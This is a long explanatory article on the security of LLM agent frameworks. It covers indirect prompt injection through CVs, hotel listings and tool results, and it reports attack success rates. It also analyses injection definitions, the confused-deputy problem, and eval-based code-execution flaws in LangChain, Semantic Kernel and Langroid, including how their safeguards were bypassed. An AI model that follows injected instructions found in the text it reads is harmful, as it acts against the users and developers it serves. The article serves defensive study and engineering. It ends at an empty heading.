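# Security of LLM agent frameworks under adversarial input

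## How an agent framework turns text into action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot open a file, query a database or send an email. An agent framework is a software library that supplies those abilities by connecting the model to tools, which are ordinary functions in code, and running the loop that passes text between them. Well-known frameworks include LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Developers call the resulting systems agents.

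*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) defines an agentic system as one that can take in information from its surroundings, plan over several steps, invoke tools or run code, and update its memory with the results. The paper traces the usual design to ReAct, an early framework that split a task into repeated cycles of thought, action and observation. In each cycle, the model writes some reasoning, names an action, and receives a text description of the result.

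Security research has concentrated on the input side of that cycle. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, about 66% dealt with attacks on the model's input. Only 4.7% dealt with the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and escapes from sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what running code can reach). The action layer also includes the wrapper, a thin piece of framework code that converts model output into a command, a query or a call to another program's interface (API).

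### A hotel search, step by step

Microsoft built a small hotel-finding agent with Semantic Kernel to demonstrate a flaw in the framework, whose search filter evaluated model output as code. The agent's handling of a harmless request shows how the agent loop is meant to run.

Before any user sends a request, the developer writes a function, `search_hotels`, with one parameter, `city`, and registers it with the framework. The framework then prepares a tool schema, a machine-readable description with the tool's name, its purpose in plain language, and the name and type of each parameter. Each user request then goes through six steps.

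1. The user types "Find hotels in Paris".
2. The framework assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool schemas, the conversation so far and the user's message. It sends all of this to the model as one sequence of tokens.
3. The model emits a tool call, a structured request naming a function and its arguments: `{"name": "search_hotels", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}`. At this point the call is still only text.
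4. The framework parses that text, looks up the name among the registered tools, compares the arguments with the schema, and calls the function with `city` set to "Paris". Programmers call this dispatch.
5. The tool runs. In Microsoft's agent it narrows the stored hotels to those whose city field matches, then ranks them by vector similarity, a numerical measure of how close two pieces of text are in meaning.
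6. The framework turns the result into text, appends it to the conversation and calls the model again. The model either emits another tool call or writes an answer for the user, which ends the loop.

Outside text enters the prompt in step 1, as the user's message, and in step 6, as the tool result. The tool result is easier to overlook because it comes from the developer's own function, but the hotels wrote the descriptions in it and anyone may have written the reviews. With a tool that reads web pages or a mailbox, most of the text entering at step 6 comes from strangers. The tool result then stays in the prompt for every later pass through the loop.

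The framework acts with its own permissions in steps 4 and 5. The function runs inside the application's process, with whatever database credentials, file access and network access that process has. The model has no permissions of its own, and neither does the author of a hotel review. But the database receives the query from the application's account, and the query doesn't record whose text led to it.

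### What a tool schema checks and what it leaves open

A schema check covers names and types. It rejects calls that name a nonexistent tool, omit `city`, or put a number where the schema requires a string. Developers can also limit a field to a list of permitted values or a numerical range, and some model providers constrain generation so that every tool call fits its schema. These measures make agents more reliable but do much less for security, because a hostile value usually fits the schema too. A field that accepts any string will accept "Paris", but also the name of a nonexistent city, a page of prose or a line of program code.

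The schema check does not establish whether the value names a city or what the tool will do with its characters. It also leaves open whether the person whose words led to the call is authorized to take the action. If the hotel agent also had a tool that cancelled bookings by number, the schema check would confirm that the number was an integer, but not that the booking belonged to the user or that the user had asked to cancel anything.

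In the .NET edition of Semantic Kernel, developers mistakenly marked a file-download helper as a tool, which let the model choose where on the host machine to save the file. The schema required only a string, so it accepted any path, and nothing else checked the value. The fix removed the model's access to the function and restricted the directories the function can write to. Microsoft advises developers to treat any parameter the model can influence as though an attacker had chosen it.

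In the hotel example, the developer wrote the tool, but many tools now come from other parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called an MCP server offers tools to a model. When a framework connects to a server, it requests a list of tools, receives a name, description and schema for each, and places these in the prompt. If the model then outputs a call to one of the tools, the framework forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

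The loop and the limits of the schema are the same as before, but a third party may have written the tool's code, results and description. The description enters the prompt before any tool has run, so it is another way for outside text to reach the model.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in a document, a web page or a tool result, and the user is normally the victim. The US standards institute NIST also calls the indirect form agent hijacking.

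*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate hides a line in their CV asking the model to approve them. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction and act on it.

A model can follow an instruction hidden in the CV because the system prompt, the user's request and the CV reach it as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token, and then the next. Developers mark which part of the sequence comes from whom, and they train models to give priority to the system prompt and the user. But the marks are also part of the input, and the priority is a tendency the model has learned from examples, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. David C concludes that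 developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate the insertion of commands into database queries.

He prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers a language model inherently confusable, so he thinks it is sensible to limit what can happen when somebody confuses it.

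In the hotel agent's case, a hotel owner could add to a listing a sentence addressed to any AI system that reads it. When a user asks about Paris, the listing comes back in step 6, and the owner's sentence may shape the next tool call. The result would be hostile output, meaning model output whose content an attacker has shaped. Hostile output can satisfy the same schema as well-behaved output, which a model produces when nobody is trying to cause harm.

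### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. In this reference, the attacker controls some of the text that the model reads, but does not control the model and cannot alter the framework's code, the system prompt or the server on which the framework runs. This covers a malicious web page passed on by an MCP server run in good faith, but not an MCP server whose operator set out to attack its users. The attacker succeeds when the framework performs an action that neither the user nor the developer authorised.

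This attacker is weak by computer security standards, since anyone who can send an email or post a review qualifies. The attacker may also try more than once.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that used almost the same threat model. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email or a file. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

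By that standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were tested, although the competition hid the models' names from participants. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to target. This interpretation slightly favors the models, because attacks that caused the harm but left a trace in the answer mostly counted as failures.

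For 2026 models, most figures come from system cards, in which developers describe a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests. But on a set of 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%.

The two tests use different attacks and count results differently. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generated OpenAI's internal attacks, and OpenAI also used that approach to train the model, which should help it on this test in particular. The Gray Swan attacks came from an open competition. The internal figure is an average over single attacks, while the external test gives the attacker 15 tries. Both tests show real progress over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27.0% on the Gray Swan set. TechRepublic's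 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives that model's failure rates in OpenAI's own tests as 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones. Indirect injection is the harder problem and matters most for an agent that reads outside text. Progress is also uneven within a model family. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, let through nearly 3% of indirect attacks.

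Anthropic's models have the lowest published attack success rates. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, and 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of up to 2.3% would still be compatible with that result at 95% confidence. VentureBeat put the browser agent's hijacking rate with the preceding model, Opus 4.8, at about 31% before safeguards, so part of the improvement may come from protections around the model. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model that differ in their safeguards. It ranks Mythos 5.1, the less restricted one, as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

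The setting an agent works in can affect an attack's chance of success more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat, citing the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. For coding agents under adaptive attack, where the attacker adjusts to the model's responses, Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

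| Model, 2026 figures | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success within 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Success within 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
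| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
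| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attacks | 2.87% | Cross |

The meaning of each figure depends on the third column. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but computed the success rate as a share of all attacks. The rate was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards and 8.0% for the model alone. The chance that an attacker gets through at least once in 100 attempts may be a good deal higher. None of these rates is the probability of a breach in a deployed product, which depends on how many attackers try, what they know, and what the agent can do.

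### Why a low rate per attempt is not safety

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is back at 63%. Repeated attempts also take little effort, since an attacker who puts a hostile sentence on a popular web page gets a new attempt each time somebody's agent reads the page.

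Repeated attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. For example, if nine of ten scenarios were impossible to break and the tenth yielded to 10% of attempts, the average success rate per attempt would be 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have broken the tenth and no others, a success rate of 10%, whereas the independence formula would predict 63% from the 1% average.

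This is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker who can choose targets will direct the hundred attempts at the weak scenario and will almost certainly succeed there. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A developer whose agent reads outside text at any scale should expect hostile arguments to reach the wrapper at some point, even with the most robust model on the market.

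## What makes model output an injection flaw

A hostile argument becomes harmful only when the wrapper builds a command, query or program around it and another component runs the result. Web applications had this problem long before language models, because they pasted text from web forms into database queries. The definitions of injection that researchers developed for web applications fit much, but not all, of what agent frameworks do.

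### Searching for a hotel in L'Aquila

Suppose the hotel agent's search tool filters its records with the template below, and the wrapper replaces `<value>` with the city the model supplies.

`city == '<value>'`

If the model supplies "Paris", the filter becomes `city == 'Paris'`, which the evaluator parses as a comparison between a field and a string literal (quoted text treated as a value). If the model supplies "L'Aquila", an Italian city, the filter becomes `city == 'L'Aquila'`, and the evaluator treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It reads the literal `'L'`, then the stray word `Aquila`, then a quotation mark that opens another literal that is never closed. This is a syntax error, so the search fails.

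The fault in this example is in the template, which works only for values without an apostrophe. No attacker was involved. The user wanted a hotel, the model extracted the right city, and the argument satisfied the schema. An attacker would look for a value that also ends the quotation early but leaves an expression the evaluator accepts, containing an operation the attacker chose. Banning apostrophes would also ban "L'Aquila", so a better repair is to pass the value separately from the expression, as a parameterised query does. The evaluator then treats the apostrophe as part of the city's name and not as the end of a quotation.

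### The structural definition

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition of these attacks. It models an application as a function that takes inputs and returns a query string. The string consists of constants the programmer wrote and inputs that have gone through a filter, such as one that alters quotation marks. The programmer also chooses which grammatical categories an input may belong to, such as numbers or the contents of a string. Any text in a chosen category is a "valid syntactic form".

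A finished query *q* is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

1. *q* has a valid parse tree, meaning that the language's grammar can break it down into parts.
2. At least one filtered input in *q* is not a valid syntactic form in that tree. In other words, no single node of an allowed category covers exactly that input.

"Paris" is harmless because a single node, the contents of the string literal, covers its five letters. A value that closes the quotation and adds an operation spans several nodes, so it meets the second condition. The apostrophe in "L'Aquila" stops the filter from parsing, so the value fails the first condition and does not count as an attack. Su and Wassermann included that condition because a query that does not parse would not run anyway.

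For a developer, though, the failed search is evidence of the same flaw an attacker would use. A wrapper has an injection flaw if a value meant as data can change the structure of the text around it. An injection attack is a particular value that does this while the resulting text still parses.

Su and Wassermann built their definition into a tool called SQLCheck, which marks where each input begins and ends, parses the finished query, and blocks it if an input does not fit an allowed category. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. SQLCheck stopped all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. The attack inputs came from security advisories and similar lists, so nobody had written them to defeat SQLCheck. In the hotel agent, SQLCheck would stop the attacker, but it also blocks queries that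 do not parse, so the user still could not find a room in L'Aquila.

### Code and values

Ray and Ligatti argue in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that structure is the wrong test for injection because it misses some attacks and flags some harmless inputs. In one attack that it misses, a query compares a stored PIN with whatever the user enters. If the user enters a function call, a single node in the parse tree covers the whole call. SQLCheck will let the call through if the programmer has allowed that node's syntactic category, and the database will run the function. The programmer could forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that an engineer would know exactly which categories to allow.

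SQLCheck can report an attack even when the user has supplied only data. For example, an application might ask for a file name and an extension, then join them with a dot inside one pair of quotation marks. SQLCheck reports an attack because neither input makes up the whole literal.

Ray and Ligatti's own definition separates code from values. A closed value is a term that needs no further evaluation and contains no free variables, such as a number, a string or `TRUE`. Any symbol that cannot be part of a closed value is code. An injection attack occurs when an application outputs a valid program *p* in which some symbol is both tainted (copied from an untrusted input) and code:

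there is a position *i* such that tainted(*p*[*i*]) and Code(*p*, *i*).

By this test the function call is an attack and the file name is not.

The two definitions also differ on the names of columns and tables, which a model may supply when a user asks to sort hotels by price. Su and Wassermann let the programmer allow such names. Ray and Ligatti count a name as code because the database has to look up what it refers to. Even if the wrapper checks the name against an allowlist, Ray and Ligatti would still call it an injection, but one the programmer expects and may consider harmless.

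They also proved a result about applications that always copy some untrusted input, unchanged and unexamined, into a query in a simplified form of SQL. If such an application can produce a valid query at all, some input will inject code into it. Putting quotation marks around the input does not prevent this. A developer who finds a wrapper pasting unchecked arguments into query text therefore has good reason to fix it without first looking for a working attack.

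Most tool arguments are plain values, and for these the two definitions support the same working rule. The developer fixes the command's structure and decides which slots the model may fill. Each slot takes one plain value or a name from a fixed list. A wrapper has an injection flaw if it lets model output change any part of the command outside its slot.

### Where the untrusted input begins

The untrusted input to a web application is usually what somebody typed into a form. An agent may instead read the attacker's words in a hotel review, and the resulting tool call may not repeat any of them. Ray and Ligatti's main definition covers only symbols that the application copies from its input. They acknowledge that it excludes cases where the application transforms the input, for instance by converting it to capitals. For these cases they offer a broader definition, in which any symbol whose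 value depends on untrusted data is itself untrusted.

Every token a model emits may depend on everything in the prompt, so once the prompt contains outside text, the broader version covers the model's whole output. The simplest course is to treat all of that output as untrusted. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software fault types, has moved in this direction. Cisco reports that version 4.15 added an entry on failing to validate AI-generated output and a command injection example that uses such output.

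Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, also argue that the vulnerability usually lies outside the model, in a component that trusts what it receives. The model carries the attacker's influence to that component. They built a test application with a flaw that let an attacker direct the server's web requests, and ran it with seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models. A more robust model would make the flaw harder to exploit but would not remove it.

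### When the model writes the whole query

The structural definition works when the model fills a slot in a fixed template. Because the template's structure exists before the model returns anything, the wrapper can protect it no matter how persuasive the hostile text was.

Many agents instead let the model write an entire query or program. For example, a manager asks which hotels had the most cancellations in May, and the model writes the SQL. Hostile output has no fixed structure to break, because the model supplies the structure. Under Su and Wassermann's definition, the whole query is one input, so every query counts as an attack unless the developer allows complete statements, in which case none does.

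Under Ray and Ligatti's definition, practically every such query is an injection. They discuss a similar case, phpMyAdmin, which is designed to take database queries from remote users and pass them to another system to run. They decline to judge whether such injections are malicious, since that depends on what the programmer intended.

Neither definition can distinguish a malicious query from a legitimate one in this setting, and parameterised queries do not help when the model writes the query's structure. Security depends on the program's permissions: which tables the database account can read, whether it can change them, and which files and network addresses the running code can reach.

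Some tools fall in between and let the model write only the condition that selects rows. Su and Wassermann found a similar case in Bugzilla, a bug tracker that stores users' search conditions for later use, and their definition lets a programmer allow whole conditions as input. They argued that an attacker confined to a comparison could at most change the number of rows returned. This now looks too optimistic, because Ray and Ligatti note that every major SQL system they know of lets statements call functions, including administrator-defined ones, and a function can do more than compare. A wrapper that accepts conditions from a model therefore also needs limits on functions and permissions.

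### The confused deputy

A tool call can be well formed and permitted and still serve the attacker. If text in a hotel review causes the agent to cancel a booking, the call parses correctly, and it passes the permission check because the application's account is allowed to cancel bookings.

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described this kind of fault after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

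The file name was valid. Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. The code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra permission. An agent's developer can make the same mistake by giving an existing tool a permission it was never designed to hold.

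Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have had good reason to write there. Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks.

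An agent is harder to secure than the compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An agent's tool call does not show whether the user's request or the hotel review led to it. A capability could restrict the cancellation tool to the user's own bookings but could not show that the user wanted to cancel one. *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes David C's view that a language model may not be a good fit for a system whose security cannot tolerate the risk left after precautions.

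### Tools built to run any command

Some tools are designed to run whatever command or code they receive. The structural test does not apply to them, because the slot holds the entire command. VIPER-MCP, an automated search for unsafe paths in MCP servers, excludes tools designed to run commands. Maintainers, researchers and the organisations that issue CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) have disagreed about whether misuse of such a tool is a vulnerability or intended behaviour.

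The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". By that definition, whether model output is an injection flaw depends on who should be able to choose the command.

Open WebUI, a self-hosted interface for language models, lets some users write Python tools that the server runs. In January 2026 the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a CVE issuer, published an entry claiming that a low-privileged user could run arbitrary code this way, and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. The maintainers replied in *CVE-2026-0766* (2026) that the submitted code "is the program the user asked to have run", as in a Jupyter notebook. The permission to write tools is off by default, and the documentation describes it as equivalent to shell access. The maintainers admit they closed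 ZDI's original report without explaining why. ZDI accepted their analysis in July and withdrew the entry on 2 September.

Amazon reached the opposite result for one of its own tools, which runs Python. According to the GCVE database, a crafted prompt could get code past the step at which a person must consent. Amazon had promised users this check, and it treated the bypass as the fault rather than the running of Python. Version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw.

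Responsibility is less clear when a framework supplies one part of an agent and a developer supplies another. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-46059* entry describes an indirect prompt injection flaw in LangChain's Gmail tools that lets a crafted email lead to code execution. LangChain disputes the entry, saying the code execution came from user-written code that didn't follow LangChain's security practices. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* entry nevertheless describes the flaw as a vulnerability in LangChain.

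A similar argument concerns MCP, whose clients can start a local server by running a command. Assured (2026) quotes Ox Security as saying that this behaviour underlies an arbitrary command execution vulnerability in many projects that use Anthropic's MCP code. According to an article reposted on longform.social, maintainers including Anthropic and LangChain regard the behaviour as intended or say that other controls, such as requiring user interaction, mitigate it.

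Under CVE Program rules, if there is a secure way to use shared functionality of this kind, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own entry. If there is none, the functionality itself gets a single entry. The dispute over MCP is therefore largely about whether developers can launch servers safely and whether it is reasonable to expect them to.

Issuers who cannot decide whether a flaw exists after a good-faith effort should assign a CVE entry so that people can at least discuss the issue. An entry marked "disputed" therefore does not settle the question. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-35022* covers settings in Anthropic's Claude Code that hold helper commands. The issuer, VulnCheck, scored its severity at 9.3, and the entry is marked "disputed" with no reason given.

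Open WebUI's argument holds when a person with permission to run code writes the code themselves, but not when an agent chooses a command after reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has no such permission. A developer who gives an agent a command tool should assume that anyone whose text the model reads may be able to choose the command, and should limit what the command can access.

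## Model output passed to code evaluators and object loaders

Developers know that a command tool runs commands, but frameworks have also run model output as code for tasks where few developers would expect it, such as dividing two numbers or finding the hotels in one city. They do this with a code evaluator, a function that runs text as part of the program. Python's two evaluators are `eval`, which computes the value of a single expression, and `exec`, which runs whole statements.

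Evaluators save framework authors a lot of work. A language model can make mistakes in long arithmetic, but it can usually write the expression correctly, and Python will then compute it exactly. An evaluator also lets a data filter combine conditions in any way the language permits, without separate code for each combination. A question about a table may need grouping, averaging and sorting in an order that no author foresaw. Each of these jobs needs only a small part of Python, but the evaluator provides the whole language, with the permissions of the application's process.

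### LangChain's math chain

Early versions of LangChain included a component named LLMMathChain. It prompted the model to turn a question into a mathematical expression, then extracted the expression from the reply and evaluated it. LangChain's *Migrating from LLMMathChain* uses the question "What is 551368 divided by 82?", for which the expression is `551368 / 82` and the answer is 6724.

GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) records that in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131, the chain passed model output to `exec`, so anyone who could influence that output could run arbitrary code. Safety, a vulnerability database, lists version 0.0.142 as containing the fix. The chain had a second flaw later that year, after it switched to NumExpr, a library for fast calculations on arrays of numbers. OSV's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) reports that an attacker could run code through NumExpr's `evaluate` function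 in LangChain 0.0.245. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* traces this to NumExpr's own use of `eval`, which means the chain still relied on a general-purpose evaluator after the switch.

According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, the maintainers noticed that numerous projects were using the library to parse user input, so version 2.8.5 added a check that compares each expression with a text pattern. The check forbids certain character sequences and almost all use of attributes (the named parts of an object, written after a dot). It also blocked legitimate input, including variables that the data library pandas uses internally and numbers in scientific notation. McLeod (2023), in *ANN*, then announced version 2.8.6, which loosened the pattern and let users switch the check off. Version 2.8.7 loosened the pattern again.

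LangChain has since deprecated the chain. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* recommends building an agent with a calculator tool instead and schedules the old class for removal in version 2.0.0. An earlier LangChain notice scheduled the removal for 1.0. The listed advantages of the new design include better streaming and fewer parsing errors, but none concerns security. The sample calculator still accepts any string and passes it to NumExpr, though the only names it supplies are the constants pi and e. Much of the protection therefore depends on NumExpr's pattern.

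A calculator does not need a code evaluator. A fixed arithmetic parser can split the text into numbers and operators and compute the result itself. It reads `551368 / 82` as one number divided by another, and it stops with an error at a function call or an attribute because it has no rule for either. The parser should also cap the size of numbers and powers, since a very short expression can require an enormous calculation.

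### Semantic Kernel's search filter

Microsoft built a hotel agent to demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, a flaw its researchers described in May 2026. The flaw affected agents that used the Python edition of Semantic Kernel before version 1.39.4 and searched the framework's in-memory record store with the default filter settings. To exploit it, an attacker also needed a way to inject a prompt.

When the model called `search_hotels` with the city "Paris", the framework pasted the value into a template and evaluated the result as Python:

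`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a small, unnamed function. This one takes a record, `x`, and returns true if the record's city is Paris. The template has the same fault as the one that broke on "L'Aquila", but here any text after a quotation mark in the value can run as Python.

The framework's developers had foreseen this and put a validator in front of the evaluator. It parsed the finished filter into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which has one node for each construct in the code, and applied three safeguards:

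1. It accepted the filter only if the whole of it was a lambda expression.
2. It searched the tree for names and attributes on a list of dangerous ones, and rejected the filter if it found any.
3. It ran the filter in an environment without Python's built-in functions, such as those that open files.

Microsoft's researchers bypassed all three safeguards, and a single prompt was enough to make the agent start a program on its host machine. The first safeguard checked that the code was a lambda but not what the lambda contained. The second relied on a blocklist that lacked several names the researchers used. The third removed the usual names of Python's built-in functions, but the functions stayed loaded in the process, and Python offers other ways to reach them. The researchers also found a kind of syntax that the second safeguard never inspected, although their attack did not need it.

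Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity. The fix came out on 10 February 2026, nine days before the public entry. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) advises anyone who cannot upgrade not to use the in-memory store in production.

Upgrading does not reveal whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. Microsoft advises operators to determine when each agent ran a vulnerable version and to search the host's records from that period for unexpected programs and outbound connections. If they find any, they should assume the attacker controlled the host and replace every credential the agent could reach.

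### Why a blocklist stays incomplete

The developers could have added the missing names to their blocklist, but the next attacker would have looked for others. A blocklist works when the dangerous items are few and have fixed names, but Python has many such items, and code can give them new names.

Code can refer to a function by its usual name, through another object that holds a reference to it, or by a name that it assembles while running. A validator reads the code before it runs, so a forbidden name assembled at run time does not appear in the text it checks. The set of dangerous items also grows without any change to the wrapper, because each new Python version and each library the application loads adds functions and attributes, all of which the list's author would have to review.

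Rice's theorem implies that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it will perform a given operation, so a checker that always gives an answer must get some programs wrong. A blocklist lets through any attack it does not recognise. Making its pattern stricter causes it to reject ordinary variables and numbers too, as NumExpr's users found, and still does not guarantee that it covers every dangerous case.

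Blocklists stop attackers who copy a known attack without understanding it, and they add little overhead. They are reasonable as an additional layer behind a stronger defense.

### The four-layer repair

Version 1.39.4 of Semantic Kernel checks the filter's syntax tree in four ways:

1. An allowlist of node types admits comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic, literals and similar safe constructs. The validator rejects every other kind of node.
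2. An allowlist of functions limits which calls the filter can make.
3. A blocklist of attributes closes off those that lead from an ordinary value into Python's internal class structure.
4. A rule on names allows only the lambda's own parameter, `x`, to stand by itself.

The Paris filter passes because it consists of one comparison between an attribute of `x` and a quoted string. A filter that refers to any Python module fails the fourth check, even if no one has ever considered that module dangerous.

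An allowlist rejects any construct its author did not consider, whereas a blocklist accepts it. When an allowlist omits a harmless construct, some developer's filter stops working, the developer complains, and the author adds the construct. A dangerous construct missing from a blocklist has no visible effect until an attacker finds it. An allowlist is also easier to review, because a second person can go through a page of permitted constructs and check what each one can do. When Python gains new syntax, the validator rejects it until someone chooses to allow it.

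The third layer is still a blocklist because a filter has to read fields such as `city`, which differ between applications. A framework could close this gap by allowing only the fields that the developer has declared. The blocklist now has to block much less, because the other layers restrict the filter to a small part of the language before it runs. The title of the change linked in GitLab's advisory mentions only the blocking of dangerous attribute names. A developer who copied that idea into another framework without the allowlists would have a longer version of the blocklist that had already failed.

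Restricting syntax also leaves the original fault in the template: a value that escapes its quotation marks can still change which records match, and a search for "L'Aquila" can still fail. When a search needs only an equality test, the wrapper can perform it without building any code:

```python
def matches(record, field, value):
    if field not in {"city", "country"}:
        raise ValueError("unknown field")
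    return getattr(record, field) == value
```

The developer writes the list of fields, and the value is treated as data even if it contains an apostrophe. For more complex searches, the model can return a list of conditions, each with a field, an operator and a value, and the wrapper can check each part separately before applying the conditions.

### Langroid's table agent

Langroid, another Python framework, has an agent that answers questions about tables. If a user asks for the average room price in each city, the model might write `df.groupby("city")["price"].mean()`, where `df` is the table. The framework evaluates the expression and returns the result. As with model-written SQL, the model writes the whole expression, so there is no fixed template to protect.

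The agent's evaluator has now led to three advisories in fourteen months. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) reported that untrusted input could inject code through pandas `eval()`. Version 0.53.15 added warnings to the documentation and filtered the input, in the words of Averlon's *CVE-2025-46724*, "to tackle the most common attack vectors". According to Corgea's *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in LanceDocChatAgent through vector_store*, the same release filtered input to a second agent, which answers questions about documents and had the same fault. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) reported that attackers could bypass the filter in versions up to 0.59.31. The filter had an allowlist of table methods but weaker checks on other parts of the expression, and an allowlist protects an evaluator only if it covers every kind of construct the evaluator accepts.

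The third advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), concerns a different barrier, Langroid's attempt to sandbox Python's `eval`. The flaw affects both the table agent and the vector store when an agent evaluates model output with `full_eval=True`. Python's `eval` accepts a dictionary of global names and a dictionary of local names that an expression can use. Langroid passed an empty dictionary of local names as a sandbox, but Python adds its built-in functions to the global names unless the caller replaces them, and Langroid had not. The expression could therefore call any built-in function, including those that give access to the operating system. GitLab gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10, and version 0.65.2 fixes it.

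A test that called a harmless built-in function such as `len`, which counts items, would have exposed the mistake. The call should fail when the built-in functions have been removed, and here it would have worked. But removing them correctly would not have made the evaluator safe, because Semantic Kernel did remove them and Microsoft's researchers still reached the host. The two dictionaries control how an expression looks up names but don't isolate it from the rest of the process, so a table agent that needs free-form Python should run it in a separate, isolated process.

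### PraisonAI's calculator

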